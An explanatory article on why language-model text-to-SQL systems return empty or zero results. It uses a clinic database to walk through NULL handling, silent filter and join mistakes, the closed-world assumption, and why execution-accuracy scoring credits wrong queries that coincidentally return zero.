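# Empty and zero query results in language model answers, and how wrong queries give right-looking answers

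## What does it mean for an answer to rest on an empty or zero result?

Companies, hospitals and public bodies keep much of their data in relational databases, which hold records in tables with named columns. Someone writes a query in SQL, the standard language for such databases, and the database software returns the requested rows or totals. Most people cannot write SQL, so developers increasingly let a language model do it. The user types a question in plain English, the model translates it into a query (a step researchers call text-to-SQL), a program runs the query, and the model turns the result into a sentence.

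Sometimes the answer is "0", "none" or "no". That may be correct, but a query with a mistake in it can also return nothing, and the user reads the same sentence in both cases.

### From a question to a sentence

Suppose the manager of a clinic asks how many Leeds patients tested positive for malaria in 2025. The clinic's database has two tables. The table `patients` holds each patient's number, name and city. The table `tests` holds, for each test, the patient's number, the disease, the result, the year and the cost. Staff enter a positive result as `POS`. A correct query looks like this:

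```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patients.patient_id)
FROM patients
JOIN tests ON tests.patient_id = patients.patient_id
WHERE patients.city = 'Leeds'
  AND tests.disease = 'malaria'
  AND tests.result = 'POS'
  AND tests.year = 2025;
```

The `JOIN` line pairs each patient with their tests. The `WHERE` clause keeps only the pairs that meet all four conditions, and `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)` counts the remaining patients, so someone who tested positive twice counts once. The clinic recorded 40 positive malaria tests in 2025, none of them from a Leeds patient. The query returns 0, and the model writes that no Leeds patients tested positive.

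To write a query, the model needs the question and the schema, which lists the tables and their columns. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines the task as producing the most probable query given a question $q$ and a schema $S$, $\hat{Q} = \arg\max_Q \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$. This output is the *generated query*. The model can't tell from column names alone that the clinic writes `POS` and not `positive`, and the paper lists matching words in a question to stored values among the field's core difficulties.

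Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, built a bare version of the whole chain on top of 8.6 million Chicago crime records. One step reads the table definitions, the next has the model write a query, another runs it, and the last gives the model the first ten rows to summarise. They scored running SQL, correct results and accurate sentences separately, because each can fail while the others succeed. In every configuration they tried, roughly four to six of the 96 test questions per run led to a query that ran without error and returned the wrong result. The sentences went wrong too. One query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806, and of 849 answers that should have repeated a single large number, only 47% did so exactly. (Those copying errors stopped abruptly partway through the experiment, although nobody had changed the code.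 A change at the company hosting the model is one unconfirmed explanation.)

Users can catch some errors by checking the data behind an answer. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that links its answers to the underlying query results so that employees can inspect the rows, but a zero result leaves no rows to inspect.

### The forms that "nothing" takes in SQL

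Strictly speaking, a query gives an *empty result* when it runs without error and returns no rows. If no records match, a query for the names of Leeds patients with positive malaria tests gives an empty result, but a query for the number of those patients returns one row containing 0.

The difference comes from the way SQL handles aggregates, functions such as `COUNT`, `SUM` and `MAX` that reduce many rows to one value. According to the documentation of the database system PostgreSQL, a query with an aggregate and no `GROUP BY` clause treats its rows as one group and returns one row, unless a further condition (`HAVING`) removes it. When there are no rows to aggregate, `COUNT` returns 0 and the other standard aggregates return NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. The PostgreSQL manual warns that a sum of no rows is null, "not zero as one might expect". SQLite's *Built-in Aggregate Functions*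 explains that the SQL standard requires this but describes it as a design problem in the language, so SQLite also provides a non-standard function, `total()`, that returns 0.0. In other systems, programmers wrap the sum in `COALESCE`, which replaces NULL with a value they choose. If they choose 0, nobody can tell from the result whether there were no rows or the rows added up to 0.

| Request to the clinic's database, for Leeds patients with a positive malaria test in 2025 | What comes back |
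|---|---|
| Their names | No rows |
| How many there are (`COUNT`) | One row holding 0 |
| The total or highest cost of their tests (`SUM`, `MAX`) | One row holding NULL |
| The total cost, with `COALESCE(..., 0)` | One row holding 0 |
| How many there are, by city (`GROUP BY`) | No groups, hence no rows |

Grouped queries can leave out zeros entirely. If the manager asks for positive malaria patients in each city, rather than only in Leeds, the usual query lists the cities that have some and omits Leeds. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) treats this as a real choice between two readings of a request, a count over entities with matching rows (an inner join, in SQL terms) and a count over all entities that keeps the zeros (an outer join). The choice matters most when the question is about the zeros. When asked which Chicago districts had no homicide offenses, an agent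 in the study by Rao and colleagues reported 23, but the correct figure was 4.

A count of 0 does not always mean that no row matched. In SQLite, `COUNT(*)` counts rows, while `COUNT(cost)` counts only rows where the cost is not NULL. If the clinic had three positive Leeds patients but nobody had entered the cost of their tests, `COUNT(cost)` would return 0. The result can also depend on the database software. jOOQ's *How to Group By “Nothing” in SQL* gives the example of a count over no rows with an empty `GROUP BY ()`, which returns no row in Oracle, DB2 and SQL Server but returns a row in PostgreSQL.

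Researchers define "empty" differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) cleaned up WikiSQL, a collection of about 80,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, each with a query. They counted a result as empty if it had no rows or held only a NULL from an aggregate, but not if it was a count of 0. By that definition, 49.25% of the collection's queries returned empty results, mostly because of mismatched capital letters. *MCI-SQL* (2026), which presents a system that corrects its own queries, instead groups a count of 0 with an empty list and handles NULL separately. In *SDE-SQL* (2025), the instructions to the model use the word "NULL" for any query that finds no matching data, so the model may never see which form the database returned.

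One question in WikiSQL is how many people attended a baseball game when the opponent was "twins". The dataset's query used `COUNT` and returned 0. Pihulski and colleagues replaced it with `SUM`, the right function for adding up attendance, but got NULL because the table spells the team "Twins". With the capital letter, the sum is 23,849. A model could report either 0 or NULL as "nobody attended". A *zero-valued answer* is an answer of 0, "none" or "no" that rests on an empty result or a count of zero. Its wording usually doesn't show what form the result took.

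### What a zero can mean

The simplest possibility is that nothing in the world fits the question. If no Leeds patient had malaria, the clinic's 0 is correct. *Memo-SQL* (2026) gives the ordinary example of a newly launched shop with few transactions, where a correct search for customers who spent more than 1,000 on electronics in 2024 may well find none. The paper objects to an evaluation procedure that discards empty results when choosing among candidate queries, because this assumes that a correct query always returns something.

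An empty result can also mean that the thing happened but the database does not record it. Xu and colleagues show their agent explaining why figures for the use of connectors, a ChatGPT feature, dipped in December 2025. A logging fault had begun on November 13, and the older source of usage data went empty. People were still using connectors, but a correct query against that source would have found no use. The better response in this case is *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer and says that the data do not support an answer.

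A zero can also come from a wrong query, when the data contain what the user wants but a condition, a join or the choice of table excludes it. The baseball query is one example, and any query for positive results at the clinic that filters on the word `positive` is another. Xu and colleagues give zero rows caused by an incorrect join or filter as their example of an intermediate result that looks wrong and sends the agent back to investigate.

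Finally, the tool may have failed silently. For example, the query may have timed out or the connection dropped, and the surrounding program passed on an empty list instead of an error. Rao and colleagues count "Nothing was found" as a faithful answer if the query ran and returned no rows, but give it the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, if the query failed or never ran. *EvoSQL* (2026) likewise has separate scores for a query that raises an error, one that times out and one that runs but returns nothing, with an exception for questions that explicitly expect no rows.

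These possibilities can occur together, as when a query is wrong but nothing in the world fits anyway. So it helps to judge the answer separately from the query that produced it. A *true zero* is a zero-valued answer that a correct query would also give, and a *false zero* is one that a correct query would not give. A wrong query can produce a true zero by luck. A true zero may still be wrong about the world, because a correct query can only find what someone recorded.

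### The closed-world assumption

Going from "no such row" to "no such patient" requires an assumption about the database. Reiter (1977) gave the standard account of this assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. His example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If he finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, he concludes that the flight does not connect them, although the database does not state this. The conclusion depends on a convention he named the *closed-world assumption*, which treats a positive fact as false if it does not follow from the database.

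In symbols, let $DB$ be the facts in the database and $P(c)$ a positive statement, such as "teacher c teaches student B". A closed-world answer is one that follows from

$$DB \cup \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\},$$

that is, from the recorded facts together with the negation of every positive fact that the records do not imply. Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, only $DB$ itself counts, and whatever it leaves open stays unknown.

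Reiter illustrated the difference with four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). In his table, a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The query asks who does not teach B. On the open-world reading, the answer is the empty set, because the table doesn't list anyone as not teaching B. On the closed-world reading, the answer is c and d, which is what most people would expect. To get that answer without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to add eight negative facts to the four positive ones, and in a large database the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

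The convenience has a price, and Reiter was explicit about it. Leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". He thought most applications met that condition. (He also showed that the assumption can produce contradictions. If a database holds only the statement "P(a) or P(b)", neither half follows from it, so the rule negates both. Plain tables of facts like the clinic's avoid this trouble.)

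For the clinic, the step from 0 to "no Leeds patients tested positive" is sound to the extent that the clinic recorded all the relevant tests. If some Leeds patients were tested at another hospital, the closed-world assumption turns a gap in the records into a "no". The assumption also doesn't fix a bad query. Finding no row with the result `positive` supports only the conclusion that nobody at the clinic typed `positive` into that column, which has no bearing on whether any patients tested positive for malaria.

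### The reference query and the clinic's second zero

To test whether a model writes good queries, researchers usually have people write or check a correct query for each question. This is the *reference query*, also called the gold query; Xu and colleagues write "golden" SQL by hand for the questions OpenAI most wants its agent to get right. The commonest score, *execution accuracy*, is the share of questions on which the generated query and the reference query return the same result on one database. In the notation of Dave and colleagues, with $f(Q, D)$ for the result of running query $Q$ on database $D$ and $N$ for the number of questions,

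$$EX = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\hat{Q}_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i)\big].$$

Two queries can return the same result on one database without being equivalent. *Query equivalence* requires them to return the same result on every possible database with that schema. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, point out that no general procedure can decide equivalence for all SQL queries. Execution accuracy is used as a substitute, but it only compares results. On sparse data, it can pass a wrong query because both that query and the correct one return nothing.

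Suppose the model knows the column names but not how the staff fill them in. It writes the clinic query with `tests.result = 'positive'` and gets everything else right. No row in the table satisfies that condition, so the query returns 0 without an error. The reference query also returns 0, so execution accuracy marks the model's query correct, and the manager receives the right answer. This is a *coincidental match*, a wrong query whose result equals the reference query's result on the database at hand.

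The two queries would return different results if one Leeds patient with a positive malaria test in 2025 were added to a copy of the database, entered in the clinic's usual way.

| Database | Filter on `POS` (reference query) | Filter on `positive` (generated query) |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's records as they stand | 0 | 0 |
| A copy with one positive Leeds patient added | 1 | 0 |

An *altered database* is a copy of a database with rows added, removed or changed so that wrong queries give different results from right ones. On the altered database in this example, the generated query returns a false zero, and it would still return 0 if the clinic added a thousand such patients.

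## How does a wrong query return nothing without raising an error?

Database software raises an error only when it cannot run a query. It checks the grammar, looks up the names of the tables and columns and, in stricter systems, checks that the compared values have compatible types. Then it tests the conditions against the rows. If no row meets them, the result is empty, which is as valid as any other result. This is why the clinic query that filtered on `positive` ran normally.

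Several unrelated mistakes end the same way. In the examples below, a correct count of the clinic's positive malaria tests in 2025 gives 40.

### Values, joins and contradictions

The value in the query may differ from the stored one by a single character. The clinic's staff write `malaria` in lower case.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tests
WHERE disease = 'Malaria' AND result = 'POS' AND year = 2025;  -- returns 0
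```

By default, PostgreSQL and SQLite treat capital and small letters as different in a comparison like this. MySQL and SQL Server usually don't, so the same query could return 40 there. Spaces matter too. *Leveraging LLMs in Scholarly Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Taffa and Usbeck, 2023) describes a reference query that filtered on "Jacquard dataset" with a space before the J. The paper's model wrote the name without the space, as most people would, and its query returned nothing.

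A query can also return nothing because it uses a reasonable synonym for the term the service expects. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of web services that AI agents use as tools, describes a commercial people-search service that returned zero records for the job level `vice_president`. The service uses a different term for that level, but its published schema describes the field only as text, so a caller can't learn the accepted terms from it. The response carried the ordinary success code, and a reader would conclude that companies of the size searched have no vice presidents.

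A join misses matches when two columns store the same information in different forms. If the clinic buys separate invoicing software that writes patient `0412` as `P-0412`, an inner join on patient ID returns no rows for that patient and raises no error.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM patients
JOIN invoices ON invoices.patient_no = patients.patient_id;  -- returns 0
```

Both columns exist and both hold text, so the query is valid. Designers can prevent such mismatches by declaring a foreign key, a rule that every value in one column must also appear in another. But SQLite doesn't enforce these rules unless the developer turns enforcement on. According to Debian's copy of SQLite's *Quirks, Caveats, and Gotchas*, this is because many databases already contained foreign keys, some of them incorrect, by the time SQLite added enforcement in 2009. So a model can follow a foreign key listed in the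 schema and still join two columns whose values never match.

Conditions can also contradict each other. If the manager asks how many patients had tests for both malaria and dengue, a literal translation gives this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM tests
WHERE disease = 'malaria' AND disease = 'dengue';  -- returns 0
```

A query for patients with two diseases returns no rows if its `WHERE` clause requires both diseases in the same row, because each row names only one disease. A correct query has to find two rows that belong to the same patient. A reversed range also returns no rows. PostgreSQL treats `a BETWEEN x AND y` as `a >= x AND a <= y`, so `year BETWEEN 2025 AND 2023` matches no year. Only `BETWEEN SYMMETRIC` swaps the two ends when they are reversed.

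Some wrong queries return 0 on every possible database, so a program could in principle detect the fault from the query alone. But checking whether `disease = 'Malaria'` is wrong requires looking at the stored values. *Post-SQLFix* (2026), which presents a system for repairing generated SQL, therefore handles empty results in a separate step, after its rule-based checks and with evidence from the data.

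### Missing values

NULL causes two further kinds of empty result. Suppose someone wants to know how many tests have no cost entered.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tests
WHERE cost = NULL;  -- returns 0
```

A query that counts missing costs with `WHERE cost = NULL` returns 0 however many costs are missing. A comparison in SQL can be true, false or unknown, and a comparison with NULL is unknown. In PostgreSQL, `7 = NULL` and `7 <> NULL` both give null. A `WHERE` clause keeps a row only if its condition is true, so this one drops every row. The correct condition is `cost IS NULL`.

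A mistake with `NOT IN` is harder to spot because the query doesn't mention NULL. Suppose the manager asks which registered patients have never had a test, and the laboratory has one sample recorded without a patient number.

```sql
SELECT name FROM patients
WHERE patient_id NOT IN (SELECT patient_id FROM tests);  -- no rows
```

Take patient 7, who has never had a test, and suppose that the `tests` table holds only patient 3 and the unnumbered sample. The software expands the condition into a chain of inequalities:

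$$7 \text{ NOT IN } (3, \text{NULL}) = (7 \neq 3) \wedge (7 \neq \text{NULL}) = \text{true} \wedge \text{unknown} = \text{unknown}.$$

Patient 7 drops out because the condition is unknown, and patient 3 drops out because it is false. The single NULL empties the result regardless of how many patients the clinic has. PostgreSQL's *Row and Array Comparisons* documents this behaviour and notes that the result is null, "not true as one might naively expect". boringSQL, a site about PostgreSQL, demonstrates it on a table of four products. The query should return two of them and returns none, and both come back once the NULL is gone. The site recommends `NOT EXISTS`, which checks whether a matching row exists and so avoids the problem. (A change made for PostgreSQL 19 speeds up some `NOT IN` queries but leaves their results alone.)

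The clinic might well have tested every registered patient, so a manager could easily believe this empty result.

### Dates and time zones

Suppose a table `visits` records when each patient arrived, in a column `seen_at` that holds both the date and the time.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits
WHERE seen_at = '2025-03-14';  -- returns 0
```

PostgreSQL reads a date without a time as midnight at the start of that day, so a query for patients whose arrival time equals March 14 finds only those who arrived at exactly midnight. A correct query covers the whole day, from March 14 up to but not including March 15.

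A query can miss records when it ignores time zones. In summer, clocks in Leeds run one hour ahead of UTC, the reference time in which many systems store events. If a patient arrives at 00:30 on July 1, a database that uses UTC records the arrival as 23:30 on June 30. A search for stored times between 00:00 and 01:00 on July 1 misses this patient, and it returns nothing if nobody else came in that night.

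SQLite has no date type, so applications store dates as text, as seconds since 1970 or as a day number. When SQLite compares values, it treats every number as less than any text. If `seen_at` holds seconds, `seen_at >= '2025-03-14'` therefore matches no visits, and `seen_at < '2025-03-14'` matches all of them.

Pan writes in *Text-to-SQL in Production* that a model has no clock, so it has to guess which dates "last 30 days" covers unless the developer supplies today's date. He also writes that models almost never convert time zones correctly without explicit instructions. His article is an engineer's blog post and gives no measurements for that claim, but the remedy he implies, putting the date and time zone in the prompt, takes little effort.

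### Access rules that hide rows

A correct query can return nothing too. Many organisations use row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see. Microsoft gives the example of a hospital where nurses can view only their own patients' rows. In SQL Server, this filter works like an extra `WHERE` clause that the database adds to every query. The application receives no sign that rows are missing, and it gets an empty result if the filter removes them all.

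PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes similar behaviour. When an administrator switches row security on for a table but writes no policy, ordinary users see no rows. If the clinic did this to its `tests` table and the language model connected through an ordinary account, even the right query would fail:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tests
WHERE disease = 'malaria' AND result = 'POS' AND year = 2025;  -- returns 0
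```

PostgreSQL returns the error "permission denied" when a user has no right to read a table or column, but a row security policy can hide rows without raising an error. In the manual's example, a policy requires an administrator to connect locally. When the administrator connects over the network, a query on the same table returns 0 rows.

When a query returns zero because a row-level security policy hides the matching rows, rewriting the query can't fix the result, and a model that tries will only replace a correct query with a wrong one. If PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting is off, the database raises an error whenever a policy would have filtered the result. The manual suggests this for backups, where silently missing rows could be disastrous, but a question-answering system could also use it to check whether a zero came from the data or from its permissions.

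The trade-off is awkward for developers because row-level security is good practice. Pan recommends it so that a model can write any query without exposing other people's data.

### Unknown names in SQL and other query languages

A misspelled column name is easy to catch in SQL. If a model writes `reslt` instead of `result`, the database finds no such column and raises an error. The database can check the name because a table's columns must be defined before data is added.

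Standard SQL uses double quotes for column names and single quotes for text, but SQLite treats a double-quoted word as text if it matches no column.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tests
WHERE "reslt" = 'POS';  -- returns 0 in SQLite
```

SQLite compares the word "reslt" with the word "POS" and drops every row because they differ. SQLite's developers call this behavior a misfeature but have kept it so that older applications continue to work. Application developers can switch it off.

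Graph databases are more permissive. SPARQL is the standard language for querying knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of a subject, a property and a value, such as "test 81, result, POS". A SPARQL query gives a pattern with gaps, and the software returns every way of filling them. A pattern can legally include a property that nobody has ever used, so the software finds no matching triples and doesn't raise an error.

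Taffa and Usbeck asked ChatGPT 3.5 which models researchers had tested on the BoolQ dataset, using the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a database about scientific papers. The model wrote a query with plausible but made-up properties such as `isBenchmarkedBy` and `datasetName`. The query was grammatically correct but didn't produce the right answer, because its property names didn't match the ones in the graph.

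Cypher, a query language for graph databases such as Neo4j, treats a missing property as null. A condition on a misspelled property is therefore unknown for every record, as with `cost = NULL`, and the result is empty. Neo4j can attach a warning that the property name doesn't occur in the database, but the query still succeeds, and a program that passes on only the rows loses the warning. MongoDB stores records as documents, which can have different fields. A filter on a field that no document has also returns nothing.

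| System | Filter on a misspelled `reslt` | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | `WHERE reslt = 'POS'` | An error |
| SQLite, name in double quotes | `WHERE "reslt" = 'POS'` | No rows |
| SPARQL | `?test clinic:reslt "POS"` | No rows |
| Cypher | `WHERE t.reslt = 'POS'` | No rows, possibly with a warning |
| MongoDB | `find({ reslt: "POS" })` | No documents |

Flexible databases let people add new kinds of facts without a redesign, so they accept queries for properties that don't exist yet. As a result, a typing error in a query gives the same empty result as a real absence of data.

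Web services can also return too many records instead of none. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested what public services do with a misnamed filter and found that some, including the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), ignore it and return records it should have excluded. *SilentProbe* found the same with a badly formatted range of company sizes, which returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no range. The paper calls this the more dangerous failure because an empty result "at least looks suspicious to a careful consumer". That is true when the user expects to find something, but a clinic manager who is told that no Leeds patient had malaria has no reason to be suspicious.

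### How many errors does an empty result reveal?

If most wrong queries returned nothing, retrying whenever a result was empty would catch most of them. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured how well this rule works, as a baseline for a more elaborate check that uses an ontology. An ontology is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a knowledge graph and how they relate. If it states that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person, a program can reject a query for the birth date of Dublin. The paper compared ontologies written by experts, written by a language model and derived from the data.

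Most of the experiment used UniProt, a public database of proteins. The experiment generated questions from seven templates, each with a reference query, and then introduced controlled faults into correct queries. Some faults replaced an identifier with an invented one. Others swapped a class, property or constant for one of a different type, or swapped a constant for another of the same type. A small group changed the query's meaning but kept its form, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum.

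| Query | Number | Returned no rows | Flagged by the expert-written ontology | Flagged by the data-derived ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 2,986 | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Swap for a different type | 6,413 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% |
| Constant swapped for one of the same type | 1,554 | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Change of meaning | 245 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct query | 3,630 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 9.7% |

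On these artificial faults, the retry rule did better than any single ontology. It caught 79.2% of the faults that changed the answer and never flagged a correct query. The 79.2% appears to leave out swaps between constants of the same type, and including them lowers the weighted average to about 75%. But the design favoured the rule, because the program chose the type swaps so that nearly all produced combinations that don't occur in the data, and a query for such a combination will usually find nothing.

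The results on real mistakes were very different. Seven language models answered 210 test questions three times each. This gave 4,410 answers, of which 3,383 had a query the researchers could check. The retry rule caught 2.5% of the wrong answers. The paper's percentages imply that the rule flagged only about 16 answers, 13 of them wrong. After a retry, two of those wrong answers became right (15.4%, the "fixed" rate) and no right answer became wrong (0%, the "corrupted" rate).

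Almost all the wrong answers came from queries that returned plausible rows. Two annotators examined a sample of wrong answers that no check had flagged, and agreed on the cause of 41. In 21 of these, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it had the wrong filter or scope. Few involved invented identifiers, although these made up a large part of the artificial faults. One likely reason is that the models could run queries before submitting an answer, so they could notice an empty result and try another query. The 2.5% therefore measures only how many wrong answers were still based on an empty result when submitted, and the models may have encountered many more empty results before then.

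The more elaborate checks caught more real errors but raised many false alarms. The expert-written ontology flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of correct ones, little better than flagging at random. Many of the false alarms came from terms that the data used but the ontology didn't declare. Retrying after its flags fixed 28 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. A language model acting as judge caught 40.3% of wrong answers, but retrying based on its feedback fixed 40 and made 83 correct ones wrong. Ontologies could also serve as background in the prompt. Across the seven models, accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher with the ontology derived from the data than with the expert-written one, but this advantage did not carry over to a second graph.

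The study can't show how the retry rule handles a true zero, because all 3,630 of its correct queries returned rows. The rule's perfect record on correct queries follows from that choice of questions. Orzechowski and colleagues also removed five questions with empty reference answers from a separate test that used questions written by people. At the clinic, where the correct count of Leeds patients is 0, a rule that flags zeros would flag both the right query and the wrong one.

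In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) counted every empty answer as an error. This was reasonable in their study because every question in their two test sets has an answer in Wikidata, the public knowledge graph related to Wikipedia. They wanted to know how much models depend on memorised data. Wikidata identifies things by number (Skype is `Q40984`, and the property "developer" is `P178`), so a model must either remember the numbers or get them from the prompt.

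The researchers tested eleven open models with the question alone, with the right identifiers supplied, and with made-up identifiers that were translated back to real ones afterwards. On QALD-9-plus, the better-known test set, Mistral-Large wrote 447 valid queries for 471 questions when it had only the question, and 30 of them gave the correct answer. It got 279 of 460 right with the real identifiers supplied, and 212 right with the made-up ones. Several models sometimes wrote real Wikidata identifiers even when the prompt contained only made-up ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had memorised them.

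A low rate of empty answers can mean that a model writes few valid queries. On QALD-9-plus, the rates ranged from 0.01 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.59 for Mistral-Large, which was also the most accurate model when it had the right identifiers. Qwen's rate was low because 97% of its outputs were invalid. As a model gets better at writing valid queries, some of its visible errors can turn into silent ones.

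If every question in a test has an answer, a model loses no points by never accepting a zero, so the test can't show whether the model would accept a true zero. Some test sets do contain true zeros. Of the 200 development questions that Taffa and Usbeck used, 14 had reference queries that returned no answer, one of them because of a syntax error. Their system also returned no answer for those 14, and they named these empty answers as one reason for its near-perfect score.

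## Why do wrong queries match right ones more often when the answer is zero?

In the clinic example, a query that filtered on `positive` instead of `POS` matched the reference query because both returned 0. A wrong query is more likely to match when the correct answer is zero than when it is any other number, because some mistakes can't change an empty result and others make a query return nothing on almost any data.

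### Extra conditions can't change an empty result

When `AND` joins the conditions in a `WHERE` clause, each further condition can only remove rows. Write $R(A)$ for the set of rows that meet condition $A$. For any other condition $B$,

$$R(A \wedge B) \subseteq R(A), \quad \text{so if } R(A) = \varnothing, \text{ then } R(A \wedge B) = \varnothing.$$

The clinic's reference query searches for Leeds patients with a positive malaria test in 2025 and finds no rows. If the model writes the same query but adds a condition that nobody asked for, `AND tests.cost > 0`, the result is still 0. It is also 0 if the model adds an inner join to the `invoices` table, even though the patient numbers in the two tables never match, because the join has no rows to remove.

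The same mistake usually changes the result when the correct answer isn't zero. The clinic recorded 40 positive malaria tests in 2025. If nine of them have no cost entered, the query with the extra condition returns 31. An extra condition leaves a nonzero count unchanged only if every counted row meets it. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, give the example of a table of dogs, where a query for all the names and a query for the names of dogs under ten return the same list if no dog in it is ten or older.

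The argument only covers conditions that remove rows from the result. Conditions inside a `NOT EXISTS`, or joined with `OR`, can add rows. For example, suppose the question is which registered patients have never had a test. A correct query keeps patients with no row in `tests`, so it returns nothing if the clinic has tested everyone. If the model adds `result = 'POS'` to the inner query, it gets the patients who have never tested *positive*, which is probably most of them.

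### Different calculations coincide at zero

Counting tests, counting patients and adding up costs all give 0 when there are no rows, if the query replaces the NULL from `SUM` with 0. But if the clinic's 40 positive tests came from 36 patients, and the 31 tests with a recorded cost were £40 each, the three calculations would give 40, 36 and £1,240.

| Calculation | All positive malaria tests in 2025 | Those of Leeds patients |
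|---|---|---|
| Number of tests, `COUNT(*)` | 40 | 0 |
| Number of patients, `COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)` | 36 | 0 |
| Total cost in pounds, `COALESCE(SUM(cost), 0)` | 1,240 | 0 |

If the model mixes up any two of these, the answer for the whole clinic changes and the answer for Leeds doesn't.

Two different count queries can also return the same number above zero, but only with certain data. In a case from *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a generated query left out a required `DISTINCT` but was marked correct under execution accuracy because the benchmark's database had no duplicate values at the time. *SpotIt* (2025) looks for databases on which two supposedly matching queries give different results. For one pair, it found that two examination records with the same patient number were enough to make the generated query return 2 and the reference query return 1.

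*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) describes an agent that had to count the distinct customers who bought a grocery product in 2025. It counted orders instead. Each buyer in its database had placed exactly one order, so both counts were 10. On an altered database where two customers had placed five orders between them, the correct answer was 12 and the agent's query returned 15. The counts matched at 10 only because there were no repeat buyers, but with no buyers at all, both would necessarily have been zero.

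### A missing condition need not match

If the model leaves out a condition, the query may find rows even when the full query finds none. Without `tests.result = 'POS'`, the clinic query counts Leeds patients who had any malaria test in 2025. If it returns 25 instead of 0, it counts as wrong under execution accuracy.

A query that leaves out a condition can still match by luck. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a search for employees that omits the condition `Salary > 50000`. It passes if all the relevant employees in the test data earn more than that. When the right answer is zero, a missing condition makes no difference if the remaining conditions already exclude every row. For example, if the clinic had no Leeds patients, the model could drop the conditions on disease, result and year and still get 0.

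The fewer records a database has related to a question's subject, the more of the query the model can get wrong without changing the answer. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) notes that very different queries can all return empty results on the same database. It recommends comparing queries on other databases too, especially when the result is empty.

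Writing `positive` for `POS` replaces a condition with one that no row meets. A query with this kind of mistake always returns zero, so it matches the right query when the correct answer is zero and gives a false zero otherwise.

### How much evidence is a zero?

A little probability shows how these effects combine. Call a generated query right if it is equivalent to the reference query, and wrong otherwise. The calculation needs five numbers:

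- $p$ is the chance that the generated query is right.
- $z$ is the share of questions whose true answer is zero.
- $w_0$ is the chance that a wrong query returns zero when the true answer is zero.
- $w_1$ is the chance that a wrong query returns zero when the true answer is not zero.
- $c$ is the chance that a wrong query returns the correct answer when that answer is not zero.

Assume that the model is right equally often on both kinds of question. A zero can then come about in three ways. The query is right and the true answer is zero, with probability $pz$. Or the query is wrong and returns zero, either where the truth is zero, with probability $(1-p)zw_0$, or where it isn't, with probability $(1-p)(1-z)w_1$. The share of zeros that come from a right query is therefore

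$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{zero}) = \frac{pz}{pz + (1-p)\big(zw_0 + (1-z)w_1\big)}.$$

A user who has only the model's answer is in this position. A researcher with a reference query also knows that the two results match. For matching zeros, only the cases where the truth is zero remain, and $z$ cancels:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{matching zero}) = \frac{(1-p)zw_0}{pz + (1-p)zw_0} = \frac{(1-p)w_0}{p + (1-p)w_0}.$$

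For matches on any other answer, $c$ takes the place of $w_0$:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{matching non-zero answer}) = \frac{(1-p)c}{p + (1-p)c}.$$

As an illustration, the invented values $p = 0.8$, $z = 0.05$, $w_0 = 0.7$, $w_1 = 0.3$ and $c = 0.02$ give the following counts over 10,000 questions.

| | True answer is zero | True answer is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 9,500 |
| Right queries | 400 | 7,600 |
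| Wrong queries that return zero | 70 | 570 |
| Wrong queries that return the correct non-zero answer | none | 38 |
| Other wrong queries | 30 | 1,292 |

The model returns zero 1,040 times. Of those zeros, 400 (about 38%) come from correct queries, and another 70 are true but come from wrong queries that got the answer by luck. The other 570 are false, so a user who believes every zero is misled more than half the time, even though the model writes a correct query for four questions in five.

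Comparing answers with those from a reference query removes the false zeros and leaves 470 matching zeros. Wrong queries produced 70 of these (about 15%), but only 38 of the 7,638 matching non-zero answers (0.5%). Before seeing any result, a researcher should be 80% confident that a query is right. A matching non-zero answer raises that confidence to 99.5%, while a matching zero raises it to only 85%.

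Questions with a true answer of zero make up a twentieth of this invented test but supply 70 of its 108 coincidental matches.

### What drives the result

The share of zeros that come from a right query depends heavily on $w_1$, the chance that a mistake empties a result that should have contained something. The next table varies $w_1$ and keeps the other four numbers fixed.

| $w_1$ | Share of zeros from a right query |
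|---|---|
| 0.025 | 77% |
| 0.07 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 20% |

The lowest value is the rate Orzechowski and colleagues found for models' actual wrong answers, and the highest is their rate for artificial faults with invented identifiers.

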